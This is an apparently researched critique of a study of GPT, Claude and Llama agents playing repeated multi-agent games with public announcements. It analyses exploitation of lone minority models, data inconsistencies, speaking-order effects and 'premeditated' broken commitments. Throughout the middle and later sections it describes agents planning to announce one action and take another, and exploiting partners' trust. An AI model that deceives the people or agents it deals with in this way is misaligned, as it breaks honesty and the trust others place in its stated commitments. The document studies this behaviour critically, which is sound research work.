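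The Volunteer's Dilemma shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The lone Llama volunteered more often than its partners, by 53 percentage points among GPT agents and 62 among Claude agents. It earned 0.37 and 0.33 less, respectively, than in all-Llama groups, while both majorities earned more than in groups of their own model. Llama majorities earned about the same as in all-Llama groups. The all-Llama baseline in this game includes a first round in which no agent volunteered in any of the 20 trials and everyone lost 5. Over the remaining nine rounds, the agents averaged 0.13. A difference of 0.3 or 0.4 from such a baseline is weak evidence.

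In Public Goods, the agents contributed so little that there was little to gain from exploiting them. In groups of five agents running the same model, GPT agents contributed about 0.3 of their 5 tokens each, Llama agents about 0.8 and Claude agents about 1.2. When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents, the whole group contributed only about half a token a round. The Llama agent earned 4.87, so it would have done better to contribute nothing and keep its 5 tokens, but the GPT agents earned slightly less than they did in an all-GPT group. The gaps in this game are low because the models had mostly stopped cooperating, so we can't infer from them what would happen in a group where the majority contributed generously or where one side had a lot to lose.

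Weakest Link had the smallest gaps between the lone agent and the majority, but some of the largest losses. A lone Claude agent among GPT agents earned 1.45 instead of its usual 5.00, and it finished 0.08 behind the others. That loss of 3.55 is larger than any loss Llama suffered in the Diner's Dilemma. Claude lost because it had joined a group that couldn't agree on a high level of effort, not because the GPT agents took anything from it, though they did earn more than usual. A lone GPT agent among Claude agents earned 3.79, about six times what it earned among its own kind, and a lone Llama agent also did better among Claude agents than among its own kind. These gains came partly at the expense of the four Claude agents in each group, whose average fell from 5.00 to 3.84 and 3.71.

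### Figures that don't agree

In the main text, Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in Weakest Link, the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol as minimal, at below 0.40. Their appendix, which lists 18 gaps for each game across the three speaking orders, supports this only for Weakest Link. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, 14 of the 18 gaps exceed 0.40 in either direction. In El Farol, 15 do, and the largest is 8.51. The main-text passage omits the fishing game, where gaps reach 1.85.

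The appendix is probably more accurate. Its figures for the Diner's Dilemma match the main text, and its El Farol figures fit the rules and the single-model results. The error matters because the paper uses the supposedly small gaps to mark the limits of its explanation, which is that models read announcements differently. El Farol doesn't fit those limits when exploitation is measured by payoff gaps, the paper's main measure, but it does when measured by harm.

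Another number differs between versions. The abstract that Shi and colleagues submitted to the conference website reports gaps of up to 5.00 points, while the paper's abstract gives no figure. No average gap in the paper equals 5.00. The number may describe a single round, since two diners who order different dishes finish that round exactly 5 points apart.

The study first appeared as a chapter of Shi's (2026) master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*. The thesis gives the same payoffs as the published paper for lone minority agents in the Diner's Dilemma, but it says the all-Llama groups announced cheap meals and mostly ordered expensive ones, with occasional cooperation. That can't be right, because five agents who mostly order expensive meals earn close to 2.00, and these earned 2.99. The published paper corrects the description.

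The payoff tables list a highest payoff of 6.00 for all-Llama groups in the fishing game, which looks wrong because the rules limit each agent's catch to 5 fish. It could be a misprint or an illegal move that the software accepted. A few illegal moves would hardly change an average over 1,000 choices, but they could affect the average for a lone agent more, since it makes only 200 choices in a condition. It would therefore be useful to know how many there were.

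### How much weight the results can bear

Shi and colleagues publish no significance tests or confidence intervals for the payoff gaps. They say they report standard deviations for their main measures, but the table of mixed-group payoffs contains only averages. With 20 trials per condition, some of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

Llama's losses in the Diner's Dilemma probably aren't due to chance. With four partners that always order the expensive meal, a lone agent's average gap in a trial must lie between −5 and 0. For a given overall average, the trials vary most if some have a gap of −5 and the rest have a gap of 0. Even then, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) would be about 0.5 for the gap of −1.55 among GPT agents and under 0.6 for the gap of −2.60 among Claude agents. Both gaps are therefore at least about three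 standard errors from zero.

Payoffs in El Farol are much noisier, with a standard deviation of 4.87 in all-GPT groups. If a lone GPT agent's payoffs vary as much, the standard error of its average over 200 rounds is about 0.34 if the rounds are independent and up to 1.09 if every round in a trial has the same outcome. The lone GPT agent's average of −0.33 among Claude agents is therefore hard to distinguish from the −0.88 that GPT agents earned in all-GPT groups. The 7.40 that a lone Claude agent earned among Llama agents is far larger than errors of this size.

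The baseline also differs in speaking order. The single-model payoffs average over all five speaking positions, whereas the lone agents in these comparisons always spoke first. This makes no difference in the Diner's Dilemma, because agents in single-model groups nearly all did the same thing. In El Farol, an agent that speaks first might be able to claim a place at the bar in any group, including one made up of its own model. Separating the effect of speaking first from the effect of being outnumbered by another model would require comparing the lone agent with the first speaker in a single-model group, but the published averages don't break down payoffs by speaking position.

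The experiment used only three models, and in the Diner's Dilemma GPT and Claude behaved identically unless Llama was present, so the evidence for exploitation consists of one model's losses to two others. Llama was also the cheapest of the three, with input priced at about a ninth of GPT's and a twenty-fifth of Claude's in the paper's cost estimate. Its losses might be specific to Llama 4 Maverick, or they might be typical of inexpensive models playing against expensive ones. A fourth model at a similar price would have helped to distinguish these explanations. All three companies have since released newer models, and the study doesn't indicate whether those would play the same way.

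The choice of prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Every agent's prompt gave its goal as maximizing its final payout, and the instructions for each step called the situation a strategic game. No condition left out this goal or replaced it with another, such as doing well for the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a different team, suggests that such wording can change behaviour considerably. Six agents paid into a common fund over ten rounds to avert a disaster. In one version the probability of disaster was zero, so paying achieved nothing, but four of the five models tested still paid. Rewriting the prompt in neutral language made no difference, but adding that only the agent's own final payoff mattered reduced these payments for most of the models. If Llama's cheap orders have a similar cause, a stronger or weaker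 statement of the goal might change how much it loses.

That experiment is the closest thing to a follow-up from outside the group, but it isn't a replication, because the agents make no announcements and the models are different (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). Its design fixes some of the weaknesses described above. Huynh and colleagues test every pair of models, giving the first model one to five of the six seats, so they can vary the numbers without changing the game or the pair. They balance the seating so that each model occupies every seat equally often, and they report confidence intervals and significance tests that treat each game, rather than each choice, as the unit of evidence. Each combination has only ten games at each level of risk, half the number of trials in each of Shi and colleagues' conditions.

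Shi, Zhang and colleagues, including four of the five original authors, later examined whether the planned lies in the earlier experiment reflect the agents or the evaluation protocol. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, they put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with no prompts mentioning deception or strategy. They varied the agents' goals but used the same model throughout, so the results can't show what happens to a minority model.

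No independent replication of the six-game experiment appears to have been published by early October 2026. A replication would be inexpensive, since the paper links to its code and Shi and colleagues estimate that the whole study cost about $1,685 for some 504,000 model calls. The Diner's Dilemma makes up a sixth of the conditions, so repeating that game alone would cost about $280 at the same prices. Shi explains in the thesis that he used only three models, compared with nine in an earlier one-shot experiment, because repeated games with several agents need much more computation. Publishing the payoffs for every trial and round would show whether the lone Llama agent learned, and adding a second inexpensive model would show whether its losses were specific to Llama.

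## Does speaking first or last protect the minority?

An outnumbered agent could benefit from announcing last, because it has heard everyone else, or from announcing first, because it can influence what the others say. Shi and colleagues tested a lone minority agent in both positions and concluded that position doesn't protect it. That is true of Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, the case they discuss, but not of GPT, which earned one and a half times as much among Llama agents when it announced last.

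### First and last in the Diner's Dilemma

Each cell below gives the figure for a lone agent announcing first, then for one announcing last. The order rates are again calculated backward from the published payoffs.

| Group | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff gap | Lone agent ordered expensive | Majority ordered expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | 0.82 → 0.23 | −1.55 → −2.45 | 69% → 42% | 100% → 91% |
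| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | 0.02 → −0.10 | −2.60 → −2.77 | 48% → 44% | 100% → 99% |
| 1 GPT, 4 Llama | 4.15 → 6.31 | 1.55 → 4.49 | 34% → 100% | 3% → 10% |
| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 5.99 → 5.54 | 4.04 → 3.56 | 89% → 88% | 8% → 17% |

The lone Llama among GPT agents did worse when it went last, entirely because of its own orders. It ordered cheap more often, which lowered its payoff by 1.04 a round. The GPT agents also ordered cheap slightly more often than before, about 9% of the time, which raised Llama's payoff by 0.45. The change in Llama's ordering is probably real. It is nearly six standard errors if the rounds within a trial are independent, but less than two if each trial consists of ten identical orders.

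Among Claude agents, making Llama announce last lowered its payoff by 0.12. About nine more cheap orders in 200 would produce the same drop, so it could easily be chance. Only one of the two Llama results therefore supports the claim that announcing last makes things worse.

Announcement order changed GPT's behaviour the most. A lone GPT agent ordered the cheap dish two-thirds of the time when it announced first and never when it announced last. Even on the least favourable assumption about clustering within trials, the difference is more than six standard errors. The Llamas earned 1.17 less than in all-Llama groups when the GPT agent announced last, compared with 0.39 less when it announced first.

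Claude's gap, by contrast, shrank because the Llamas around it ordered the expensive option twice as often, while Claude ordered almost exactly as before. This lowered Claude's payoff by 0.45 a round and barely raised the Llamas'. When GPT and Claude played each other, speaking position made no difference because both nearly always ordered the expensive option.

### Does hearing more do harm?

Shi and colleagues argue that if Llama treats the majority's announcements as trustworthy, more information leads to more exploitation, which would explain why it loses when it speaks last.

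Every agent has heard all the announcements by the time it orders, so the last speaker has no more information than the others at that point. Speaking position affects only which announcements an agent hears before making its own. A Llama agent that speaks last can adapt its announcement to the other four, but the other agents can't adapt theirs to what it says that round.

The published rates of broken announcements count against a weaker version of the explanation, in which an agent that speaks after four promises of "cheap" makes the same promise and then keeps it. When Llama spoke last among GPT agents, it broke 71% of its announcements, up from 47% when it spoke first. Speaking last, it ordered expensive in only 42% of rounds, so it must have announced "expensive" and then ordered cheap in at least 29% of them. At least half of its cheap orders therefore contradicted its own announcement.

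The announcements Llama heard may also have differed with its position. GPT agents promised the cheap dish 79% of the time when Llama announced first, and between 79% and 97% when it announced last. If the second figure is near 97%, Llama may have ordered the cheap dish more often because it heard more promises, not because it heard them earlier. Claude agents promised the cheap dish 14% of the time when Llama announced first and about 26% when it announced last, yet Llama's orders hardly changed.

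GPT's results are even harder to explain by information. The Llamas around it announced "expensive" in 85–91% of cases when GPT spoke first and in about 92% when it spoke last. GPT itself promised "cheap" in roughly 43% and 51% of rounds, respectively. Yet it went from ordering cheap most of the time to never doing so. These averages rule out the simple explanation that GPT switched because its partners started announcing something else, but they can't show whether particular sequences of announcements caused the change.

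Repeated rounds also complicate the comparison, because a first speaker knows nothing about its partners in the first round but uses its trust scores to plan in later ones. If speaking first matters because the speaker doesn't yet know its partners, the effect should be clearest in the first round, but ten-round averages can't show this.

### No general advantage in the other games

Across the 36 combinations of six games and six pairings, the lone agent earned more when it spoke last in 17, less in 18 and the same in one. There is no sign that either position generally helps.

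Speaking first should help most in El Farol, because an early speaker can claim one of the two places at the bar. A lone Claude agent among GPT agents earned 4.35 when it spoke first and only 0.90 when it spoke last. But lone GPT and Claude agents among Llamas earned more when they spoke last. Llamas almost never go to the bar, so the lone agent had little need to claim a place early. Payoffs in this game are so noisy that only Claude's drop of 3.45 among GPT agents clearly stands out from chance.

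A lone GPT agent among Llamas did better when it spoke last in every game except Weakest Link. In the fishing game, its payoff rose from 2.77 to 3.83, while the Llamas' average barely changed, from 2.01 to 1.98. GPT's tendency to play more selfishly after hearing from Llamas therefore isn't specific to sharing a bill, and it doesn't always lower the Llamas' payoffs much.

### Two minority agents, in second and fourth place

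In the Diner's Dilemma, two Llamas announcing second and fourth among three Claude agents earned 0.64 each, more than a lone Llama earned announcing first or last. The presence of a second Llama is enough to explain the difference. If every agent had ordered as it did when a lone Llama announced first, each of the two Llamas would have had one fewer partner ordering the expensive meal and would also have earned 0.64.

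When two Llamas were grouped with three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents 1.53. The gap was +2.85, compared with −1.55 and −2.45 for a lone Llama. To produce these payoffs, the GPT agents must have ordered cheap about 90% of the time and the Llamas expensive about 67% of the time, which would reverse both models' usual habits. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the reversal.

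A labelling error could explain this result. The names of the two models could be the wrong way round, since two GPT agents ordering mostly expensive meals among three Llamas ordering mostly cheap ones would look much like the other groups with a Llama majority. The two payoffs can't simply be in the wrong columns, because three agents earning 4.38 and two earning 1.53 would total 16.20, and five diners can earn at most 15 together.

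Other results for this arrangement look suspicious in the same way. In El Farol, two Llamas among three Claude agents supposedly earned 6.95 each with a gap of 6.99, while two Claude agents among three Llamas earned 7.00 with a gap of 6.98. Llamas otherwise stay at home and Claude agents often go, so it would be remarkable if they swapped behavior and earned nearly identical payoffs. The Volunteer's Dilemma results also nearly match, with payoffs of −0.02 and −0.03 and gaps of 0.46 and 0.48.

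Some of the published rates of broken announcements also seem to be reversed, so they don't answer the question. In El Farol, when two Claude agents played with three Llamas, the published rates are 97% for Claude and 52% for Llama. But when a lone Claude agent played among Llamas, Claude broke 27% or 46% of its announcements and the Llamas broke 99% of theirs.

The problem could be widespread. The gap has the same sign whether a lone minority agent speaks first or last in 32 of 34 cases, excluding the two GPT–Claude pairings in the Diner's Dilemma, where the gaps are essentially zero. In 14 of those 32 cases, the sign reverses when there are two minority agents. But some of the gaps are small, and a second agent could really change how both models play. Comparing the released code with the raw records should show which explanation is right. Until then, the reversal in the Diner's Dilemma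 is unexplained and shouldn't count as evidence that a second Llama protects the first. The lone-agent results show no similar signs of mislabelling.

### First speakers in debates

Debates about questions with a right answer offer a cleaner test of speaking order, though the agents earn no payoff. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one agent running a stronger model, the minority agent, with two running a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each seeing everything said so far, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The experiment used 798 multiple-choice questions and ten pairings of models.

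The groups answered 68.78% of questions correctly when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.43% when it spoke last. The stronger models averaged 62.32% alone, so the weaker agents contributed something in either order.

Speaking order affected influence far more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues asked each model for its answer on its own, then looked at the questions on which the two models differed and the group chose one of their answers, about 45% of the total. They measured the stronger agent's influence as the share of these questions on which the group chose its answer. This share was 79.84% when the agent spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Across ten pairings and four sets of questions, influence was higher when the stronger agent spoke first in all 40 comparisons, and accuracy was higher in 30.

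The outnumbered agent prevailed more often than not, even when it spoke last. Its influence depended on how much better its model was, and speaking last reduced that influence less when the difference in ability was larger. The stronger models were all either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, so other strong models might respond differently.

Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but their design also changes how many opponents an agent hears before it first speaks. When the stronger agent speaks last, it has already heard two answers, which usually agree. When it speaks first, the next agent has heard only one. Conformity to a majority could therefore produce part of the effect. Placing the stronger agent between the two weaker ones would help separate the explanations, but they didn't test that order.

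They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. In that experiment, the agents' answers were already written, and those placed later in the text that an agent read had more influence. The two findings are compatible because an early answer in a live debate can shape the answers that follow it, while rearranging finished answers can't change what they say.

One published debate was about how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that fixes a wheel to a shaft. When asked alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two agents on a weaker Gemini model that had both chosen the thickness of the key. It agreed with them and never mentioned its own answer, and all three kept the wrong answer to the end.

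### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the disadvantage with prompts based on personality traits. Their most successful prompt gave the stronger agent low agreeableness, telling it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. In the debate about the key, the stronger agent now held on to the shaft's diameter, and both weaker agents adopted it in the second round.

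Across all debates in which the stronger agent spoke last, this prompt raised that agent's influence by 9.55 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. This recovered less than half of the influence lost by speaking last, but about 70% of the lost accuracy. Giving the stronger agent high agreeableness lowered accuracy by 5.13 points.

Giving the stronger agent more influence didn't always improve accuracy. When the weaker agents also received a prompt to be highly agreeable, the stronger agent's influence rose further, from 68.38% to 71.43%, but accuracy fell from 68.08% to 67.23%. A weaker agent is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, and the group loses those correct answers if the weaker agents defer too readily. Prompts about extraversion mostly changed how much the agents wrote.

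It is doubtful that the personality trait itself helped. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on one pairing, GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler prompt that named the trait but gave no instructions about resisting or challenging. Of the eight personality prompts, low agreeableness for the stronger agent gave the highest accuracy, 74.17%, but the same pairing averaged about 74.4% with no personality prompt. The stronger agent's influence rose by only about 2 points. At least for this pairing, naming the trait didn't improve the group's answers, and the useful part of the original prompt may have been the direct instruction to resist.

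### Moral disputes and the first written answer

The advantage of speaking early may come partly from how models treat an answer they have already given. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was at fault in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters disagreed strongly about them. In one version, the models gave their first verdicts at the same time and then saw each other's reasoning. In the other, they spoke in turn.

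When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It initially disagreed with Gemini on 464 of the 1,000 disputes and revised its verdict in six, while Gemini revised its verdict in 412. When paired with Claude, GPT-4.1 revised 31 verdicts and Claude revised 282. Claude and Gemini revised similar numbers of verdicts when paired with each other, 341 and 333 respectively.

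GPT-4.1 was less stubborn when it spoke second. In the sequential debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude did and that both were strongly affected by speaking order in their verdicts. GPT-4.1 seems to defend a verdict once it has written one, but to be open to persuasion before that. The stronger agent in the debate about the key behaved similarly, abandoning an answer it had never stated to the group.

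Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates inertia from conformity. Inertia is how much more likely an agent becomes to choose a verdict because it chose that verdict in the previous round. Conformity is how much more likely it becomes to choose a verdict for each other agent that has already chosen it. The statistical model counts verdicts from earlier rounds separately from those given earlier in the same round, which exist only when agents speak in turn.

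Most of the debates described here had one agent on each side, so these results don't show what happens to an outnumbered model. We also can't call a model's conformity a mistake, because there is no correct verdict to check it against.

### Why influence and payoffs can point in opposite directions

In the debates, an agent did best by speaking first, but in the Diner's Dilemma, a lone GPT agent among Llamas did best by announcing last. Both results can hold because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. A debating group has one answer, so an agent can get its way only by persuading others, whereas a diner can order whatever it likes and profit without persuading anyone.

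A diner gains about three times as much by switching its own order to expensive as by persuading one partner to order cheap. When the lone GPT agent moved from first to last, it gained about 2.52 a round from the change in its own orders and lost about 0.36 because the Llamas ordered expensive slightly more often, so its payoff rose overall.

In five of the six pairings in the Diner's Dilemma, the majority's orders matched the lone agent's announcement more often when it announced first, but this isn't necessarily a first-speaker bias. With a lone Llama among Claude agents, for example, the orders matched 80% of the time when Llama announced first and 71% when it announced last. The Claude agents ordered the expensive meal almost every time in both cases, so the difference shows that Llama announced "expensive" more often when it went first, and isn't evidence that they followed it.

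The procedures also differed. Debaters gave every answer publicly, so they could only change position openly, while diners chose privately and could ignore what they had announced. A tendency to defend one's first public answer would affect a debate much more than a game where agents routinely act against their announcements.

### How to isolate the effect of turn order

A better experiment would first have all five agents announce simultaneously, to show how a lone Llama fares when no agent can respond to another's announcement. It would then put the lone Llama in each of the five speaking positions in turn. If announcing late hurts the agent because it hears more promises first, its payoff should fall gradually from the first position to the fifth. If only going first makes a difference, its payoff should be about the same in the other four positions.

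The experimenter should also report payoffs for each speaking position in single-model groups. Comparing the payoff difference between speaking first and last for a lone Llama with the same difference in an all-Llama group would show whether being outnumbered changes the effect of position. To test the effect of minority size separately, two minority agents would have to occupy all ten possible pairs of positions, not just second and fourth.

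Zhang's finding about the order of written answers suggests that the experimenter should also show the agents the announcements in a random order before they choose their actions. Otherwise, an agent's place in the speaking order might matter only because of where its message appears in the text.

The most direct test of Shi and colleagues' explanation would use recorded announcements. A Llama agent would see the same four announcements in every trial, but would read them before writing its own in half the trials and afterwards in the other half. Either way, it would have the same information when it ordered. If it ordered cheap more often when it read them first, the cause would have to be the timing itself or the effect of the timing on Llama's own announcement.

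Repeating the Diner's Dilemma with all six pairings, five positions and simultaneous announcements would take 36 conditions. With 20 trials per condition, this would cost about $480 at the original study's prices. More trials would be worthwhile, because in the worst case for clustering, it would take about 80 per condition to reduce the standard error of a difference in Llama's payoff to 0.3, half the fall measured among GPT agents. That would raise the cost to about $1,900.

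## Why the minority loses: misread announcements or a fixed habit of play

Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to a difference in how the models treat announcements. Llama agents, they argue, take others' announcements as commitments and adjust their own orders accordingly, whereas GPT and Claude agents treat announcements as non-binding. When the majority announces "cheap" but orders expensive meals, Llama orders a cheap meal and helps pay for the others' meals.

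This would explain why Llama does well among its own kind and badly among the other two models, why GPT and Claude gain nothing at each other's expense, and why the losses are largest in a game where one agent's restraint directly benefits the rest. The explanation also assumes that Llama wants to return the favour, because trust alone gives a diner no reason to order the cheaper meal. Shi and colleagues write only that Llama's behaviour is consistent with this reading of announcements. Their figures on plans, announcements and trust allow a closer test. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from the Diner's Dilemma, with the lone agent announcing first.

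### What the study measured

An agent breaks a commitment when its action differs from the one it announced. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan, written before any agent made an announcement, already differed from what it announced. For example, an agent that plans to order cheap, announces expensive and then orders cheap has premeditated the break. An agent that plans and announces expensive but then orders cheap has broken its commitment on impulse. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments that were premeditated.

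Announcement compliance is how often one agent's action matches the action another agent announced. In mixed groups, Shi and colleagues calculate it for the minority following the majority and for the reverse.

Compliance is a weak measure of whether agents follow each other's announcements, because a majority that always orders expensive "complies" whenever the lone agent announces "expensive". The four Claude agents complied with 80% of Llama's announcements and the four GPT agents with 43% only because Llama announced "expensive" at those rates in the two groups.

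Combined with Llama's order rate and its rate of broken commitments, these rates still show how often it made each combination of announcement and order. The figures for the two mixed groups are accurate to about one percentage point.

| Llama announced, then ordered | Among 4 GPT | Among 4 Claude | Among 4 other Llamas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, cheap | 20.5% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Cheap, expensive | 36.5% | 11.5% | under 1% |
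| Expensive, cheap | 10.5% | 43.5% | about 98% |
| Expensive, expensive | 32.5% | 36.5% | under 1% |

### Among GPT agents, the explanation partly fits

The GPT agents promised cheap 79% of the time and always ordered expensive, so Llama had plenty of false promises to believe.

Llama's orders also tracked those promises. Its compliance with GPT's announcements was 52%, compared with the roughly 39% expected if its orders had been unrelated to them. The difference implies that Llama ordered cheap about two times in five when a GPT agent had promised cheap, and almost never when one had announced expensive. This estimate assumes that compliance compares Llama's order with each partner's announcement separately. Small discrepancies elsewhere in the published rates suggest that Shi and colleagues may have calculated compliance slightly differently, but that would hardly change the result.

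A trusting agent would behave like this, but so might other kinds of agent. The averages would look the same if the GPT agents made most of their promises in the early rounds and Llama placed most of its cheap orders then for unrelated reasons. Llama also spoke first in these groups, so the GPT agents could adapt their announcements to what it had said. When Llama spoke last, the link between the announcements and its orders was weaker. It ordered cheap about 60% of the time after a promise to order cheap, and possibly almost half the time after an announcement of an expensive order.

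Llama promised to order the cheap option in 57% of rounds, but ordered the expensive one in nearly two-thirds of those rounds. The explanation attributes the same disregard for announcements to GPT. Llama's behavior doesn't refute the explanation, because an agent can break its own promises and still rely on other agents' promises.

Llama's trust scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that it misreads announcements. On the five-point scale, 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie, and 2 that it is probably untrustworthy. Llama gave the GPT agents an average of 1.21 in the first five rounds and 1.77 in the last five, so it had apparently concluded that they lied. The explanation could still hold, because agents see these scores only when they plan. Four new promises might sway Llama when it places its order, and a third of its broken commitments were in fact unplanned.

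### Among Claude agents, it does not

Llama lost most among Claude agents, which promised to order cheap only 14% of the time, so it had few false promises to believe. Even when a Claude agent had announced it would order expensive, Llama ordered cheap just under half the time.

Most of Llama's cheap orders in this group also contradicted its own announcements. Typically Llama announced expensive, the Claude agents then announced the same, and Llama ordered cheap. Its premeditation rate here was 87%, which means that at least 70% of its cheap orders were already in its private plan before any agent had made an announcement that round. That round's announcements can't have caused those orders. The results were similar when Llama announced last.

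Shi and colleagues offer compliance as evidence of the mismatch, but in this group the result is the opposite of what the mismatch predicts. Llama complied with 55% of the Claude agents' announcements, while the Claude agents complied with 80% of Llama's. This difference shows only what Llama announced, not that Claude is the more trusting model.

Llama's trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five, while it earned almost nothing. This trust wasn't necessarily naive, because the scale measures whether an agent does what it announces, not whether it is generous, and the Claude agents mostly did what they announced. Shi and colleagues make the same point about groups of GPT and Claude agents, whose trust in each other rose although all of them kept ordering the expensive option. In his thesis, Shi describes self-reported trust as decoupled from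 behavioural outcomes. Llama seems to have judged both opponents correctly, giving low scores to the one that lied and higher scores to the one that didn't, but it lost money to both.

A lone Claude agent and its four GPT partners must have kept lying after the third round, although Shi and colleagues report that they had stopped by the fourth. Over the ten rounds, the Claude agent broke 44% of its announcements and the GPT agents broke 66% of theirs. If they had lied only in the first three rounds, these rates would be at most 30%.

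The explanation also fits GPT's behavior poorly. GPT should order expensive whatever others announce, but when a lone GPT agent announced first among Llamas, it ordered cheap in roughly 70% of the cases where a Llama had announced expensive. GPT may have learned from the results that Llamas order cheap whatever they announce, and ordered cheap in response, but then it would be a reciprocator too.

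### Llamas among themselves

All-Llama groups provide the clearest evidence against the misreading explanation. These agents broke 98.4% of their commitments, almost always by announcing an expensive order and then placing a cheap one, and gave each other an average trust score of 1.07. If each agent had taken the others' announcements as commitments, it would have expected four expensive orders and had no reason to order cheap in return.

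In the first round, before any agent had seen a result, about 96% of orders were cheap and 96% of commitments were broken. The pattern was therefore present before the agents could have learned, over several rounds, a convention that "expensive" meant cheap. Llama's cheap orders also can't have depended on promises to order cheap, because hardly any agent made one.

None of the three models treats announcements consistently across games. Claude agents playing among themselves kept every commitment in Weakest Link, where their average trust score was 4.99, but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT's rate of broken commitments ranged from 15.3% in Weakest Link to 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama's from about 10% in the fishing game to 98.6% in El Farol. Claude's rate also changed within the Diner's Dilemma, from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second. Saying that one model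 believes in commitments and another uses cheap talk therefore describes, at best, how they play a particular game.

Llama's lies are also odd because they don't help it. A selfish diner would promise to order cheap and then order expensive, not the reverse. A result this odd should be checked against the raw replies. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined its own earlier benchmark and found that the software had recorded default values as choices when it couldn't read a model's answer. There is no evidence of such an error here, and a default of "cheap" couldn't by itself explain why Llama often ordered expensive among the other models. A count of unreadable replies would still help to check for one.

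### Three rival explanations

Llama ordered cheap more than 99% of the time among Llamas, 52% among Claude agents and 31% among GPT agents. A strictly fixed habit of ordering cheap would have produced the same orders in every group, so it can't explain these results. Llama could still have a default of ordering cheap that it partly abandons after bad results.

Llama may instead fail to see that ordering expensive is the dominant strategy. Llamas rarely order expensive when they play among themselves, so they have little chance to discover that it earns more. When Llama plays with GPT or Claude agents, the summary after each round shows that it earned 5 less than everyone else whenever it alone ordered cheap. If this explanation is right, Llama should order cheap less often as the ten rounds go on.

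Neither idea explains why Llama ordered cheap more often among Claude agents than among GPT agents, since both majorities always ordered expensive. The difference of 21 percentage points is more than four standard errors if the rounds are independent, but only about 1.4 if each trial consists of ten identical orders, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, Llama may be retaliating against liars. GPT's false promises would then have made Llama less cooperative, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues suggest.

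General concern for the group is a poor explanation of why Llama agents order cheap, even if they understand that a cheap order saves the other diners more in total than it costs the one who places it. A token contributed in Public Goods does more for others relative to its cost, yet Llama agents among themselves contributed few. None of them volunteered in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma either, when one volunteer would have spared the whole group its loss. Claude agents, by contrast, contributed the most in Public Goods and almost never ordered cheap.

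The framing of the Diner's Dilemma may be responsible, since ordering "cheap" sounds thrifty and restraint is good manners when friends split a bill. Shi and colleagues used the same story and dish names in every condition, so their results can't show whether the framing matters.

### Why the written plans may not show the cause

More than 98% of all choices in all-Llama groups were premeditated breaks, as were 96.6% in all-GPT groups. But the plans may not reveal Llama's reasons. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is itself text generated by the model and may not reflect the process behind its decision. A model could write that it wants to keep the bill down for everybody whether it orders cheaply out of habit or because it cares about everybody.

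The procedure also encourages agents to stick to their plans, because later prompts repeat the plan and so influence the action. If an agent simply copies the intended action from its plan, the break counts as premeditated. The planning prompt also asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say in public, which may suggest that the two could differ.

The companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had no planning stage. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and in about half of them the reasoning didn't mention the agent's announcement at all. They conclude that most models break promises without expressing awareness of it in their reasoning. But a model may take its promise into account without writing about it, and some providers filter the reasoning that researchers can see.

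Premeditation also varies with the agents' goals. In the resource-gathering simulation of *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi and colleagues found about four impulsive rounds for every premeditated one when GPT-5.4 agents had aligned goals. With competitive goals, the ratio reversed. The agents could stay silent, and in most premeditated rounds they planned to withhold information and sent no deceptive messages. The original experiment required an announcement every round, so an agent could conceal its intentions only by lying.

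### Experiments with scripted announcements

An experimenter can avoid relying on plans by controlling what the agents hear. Shi and colleagues did this in the companion study, using a one-shot version of the Diner's Dilemma. They tested one model at a time and dictated every announcement, including the one attributed to the model itself. With five diners, the model could have announced either dish, and between zero and four of the others could have promised to order the cheap one, which gives ten scenarios. They asked each model five times per scenario and used its most common answer.

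The orders can be worked out from the published breakdown of broken promises. Llama-3.3-70B ordered cheap in nine of the ten scenarios, including all five in which it had supposedly announced expensive. In one of those five, every other diner had also announced expensive. GPT-5 ordered expensive in all ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nine. None of the other eight models in the study ordered cheap more than three times. In groups of three and four diners, Llama ordered cheap in 12 of 14 scenarios.

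This is the best available evidence that Llama orders cheap by default. The game is played only once, so Llama could not have been learning from earlier rounds or protecting later ones, and it ordered cheap even when nobody had promised to do the same. The test also reproduces the strange combination of announcing expensive and ordering cheap. However, the results would fit equally well if Llama failed to see the dominant strategy, and the test used an older model than the Llama 4 Maverick in the repeated games. A model may also give less weight to an announcement the experimenter wrote for it than to its own.

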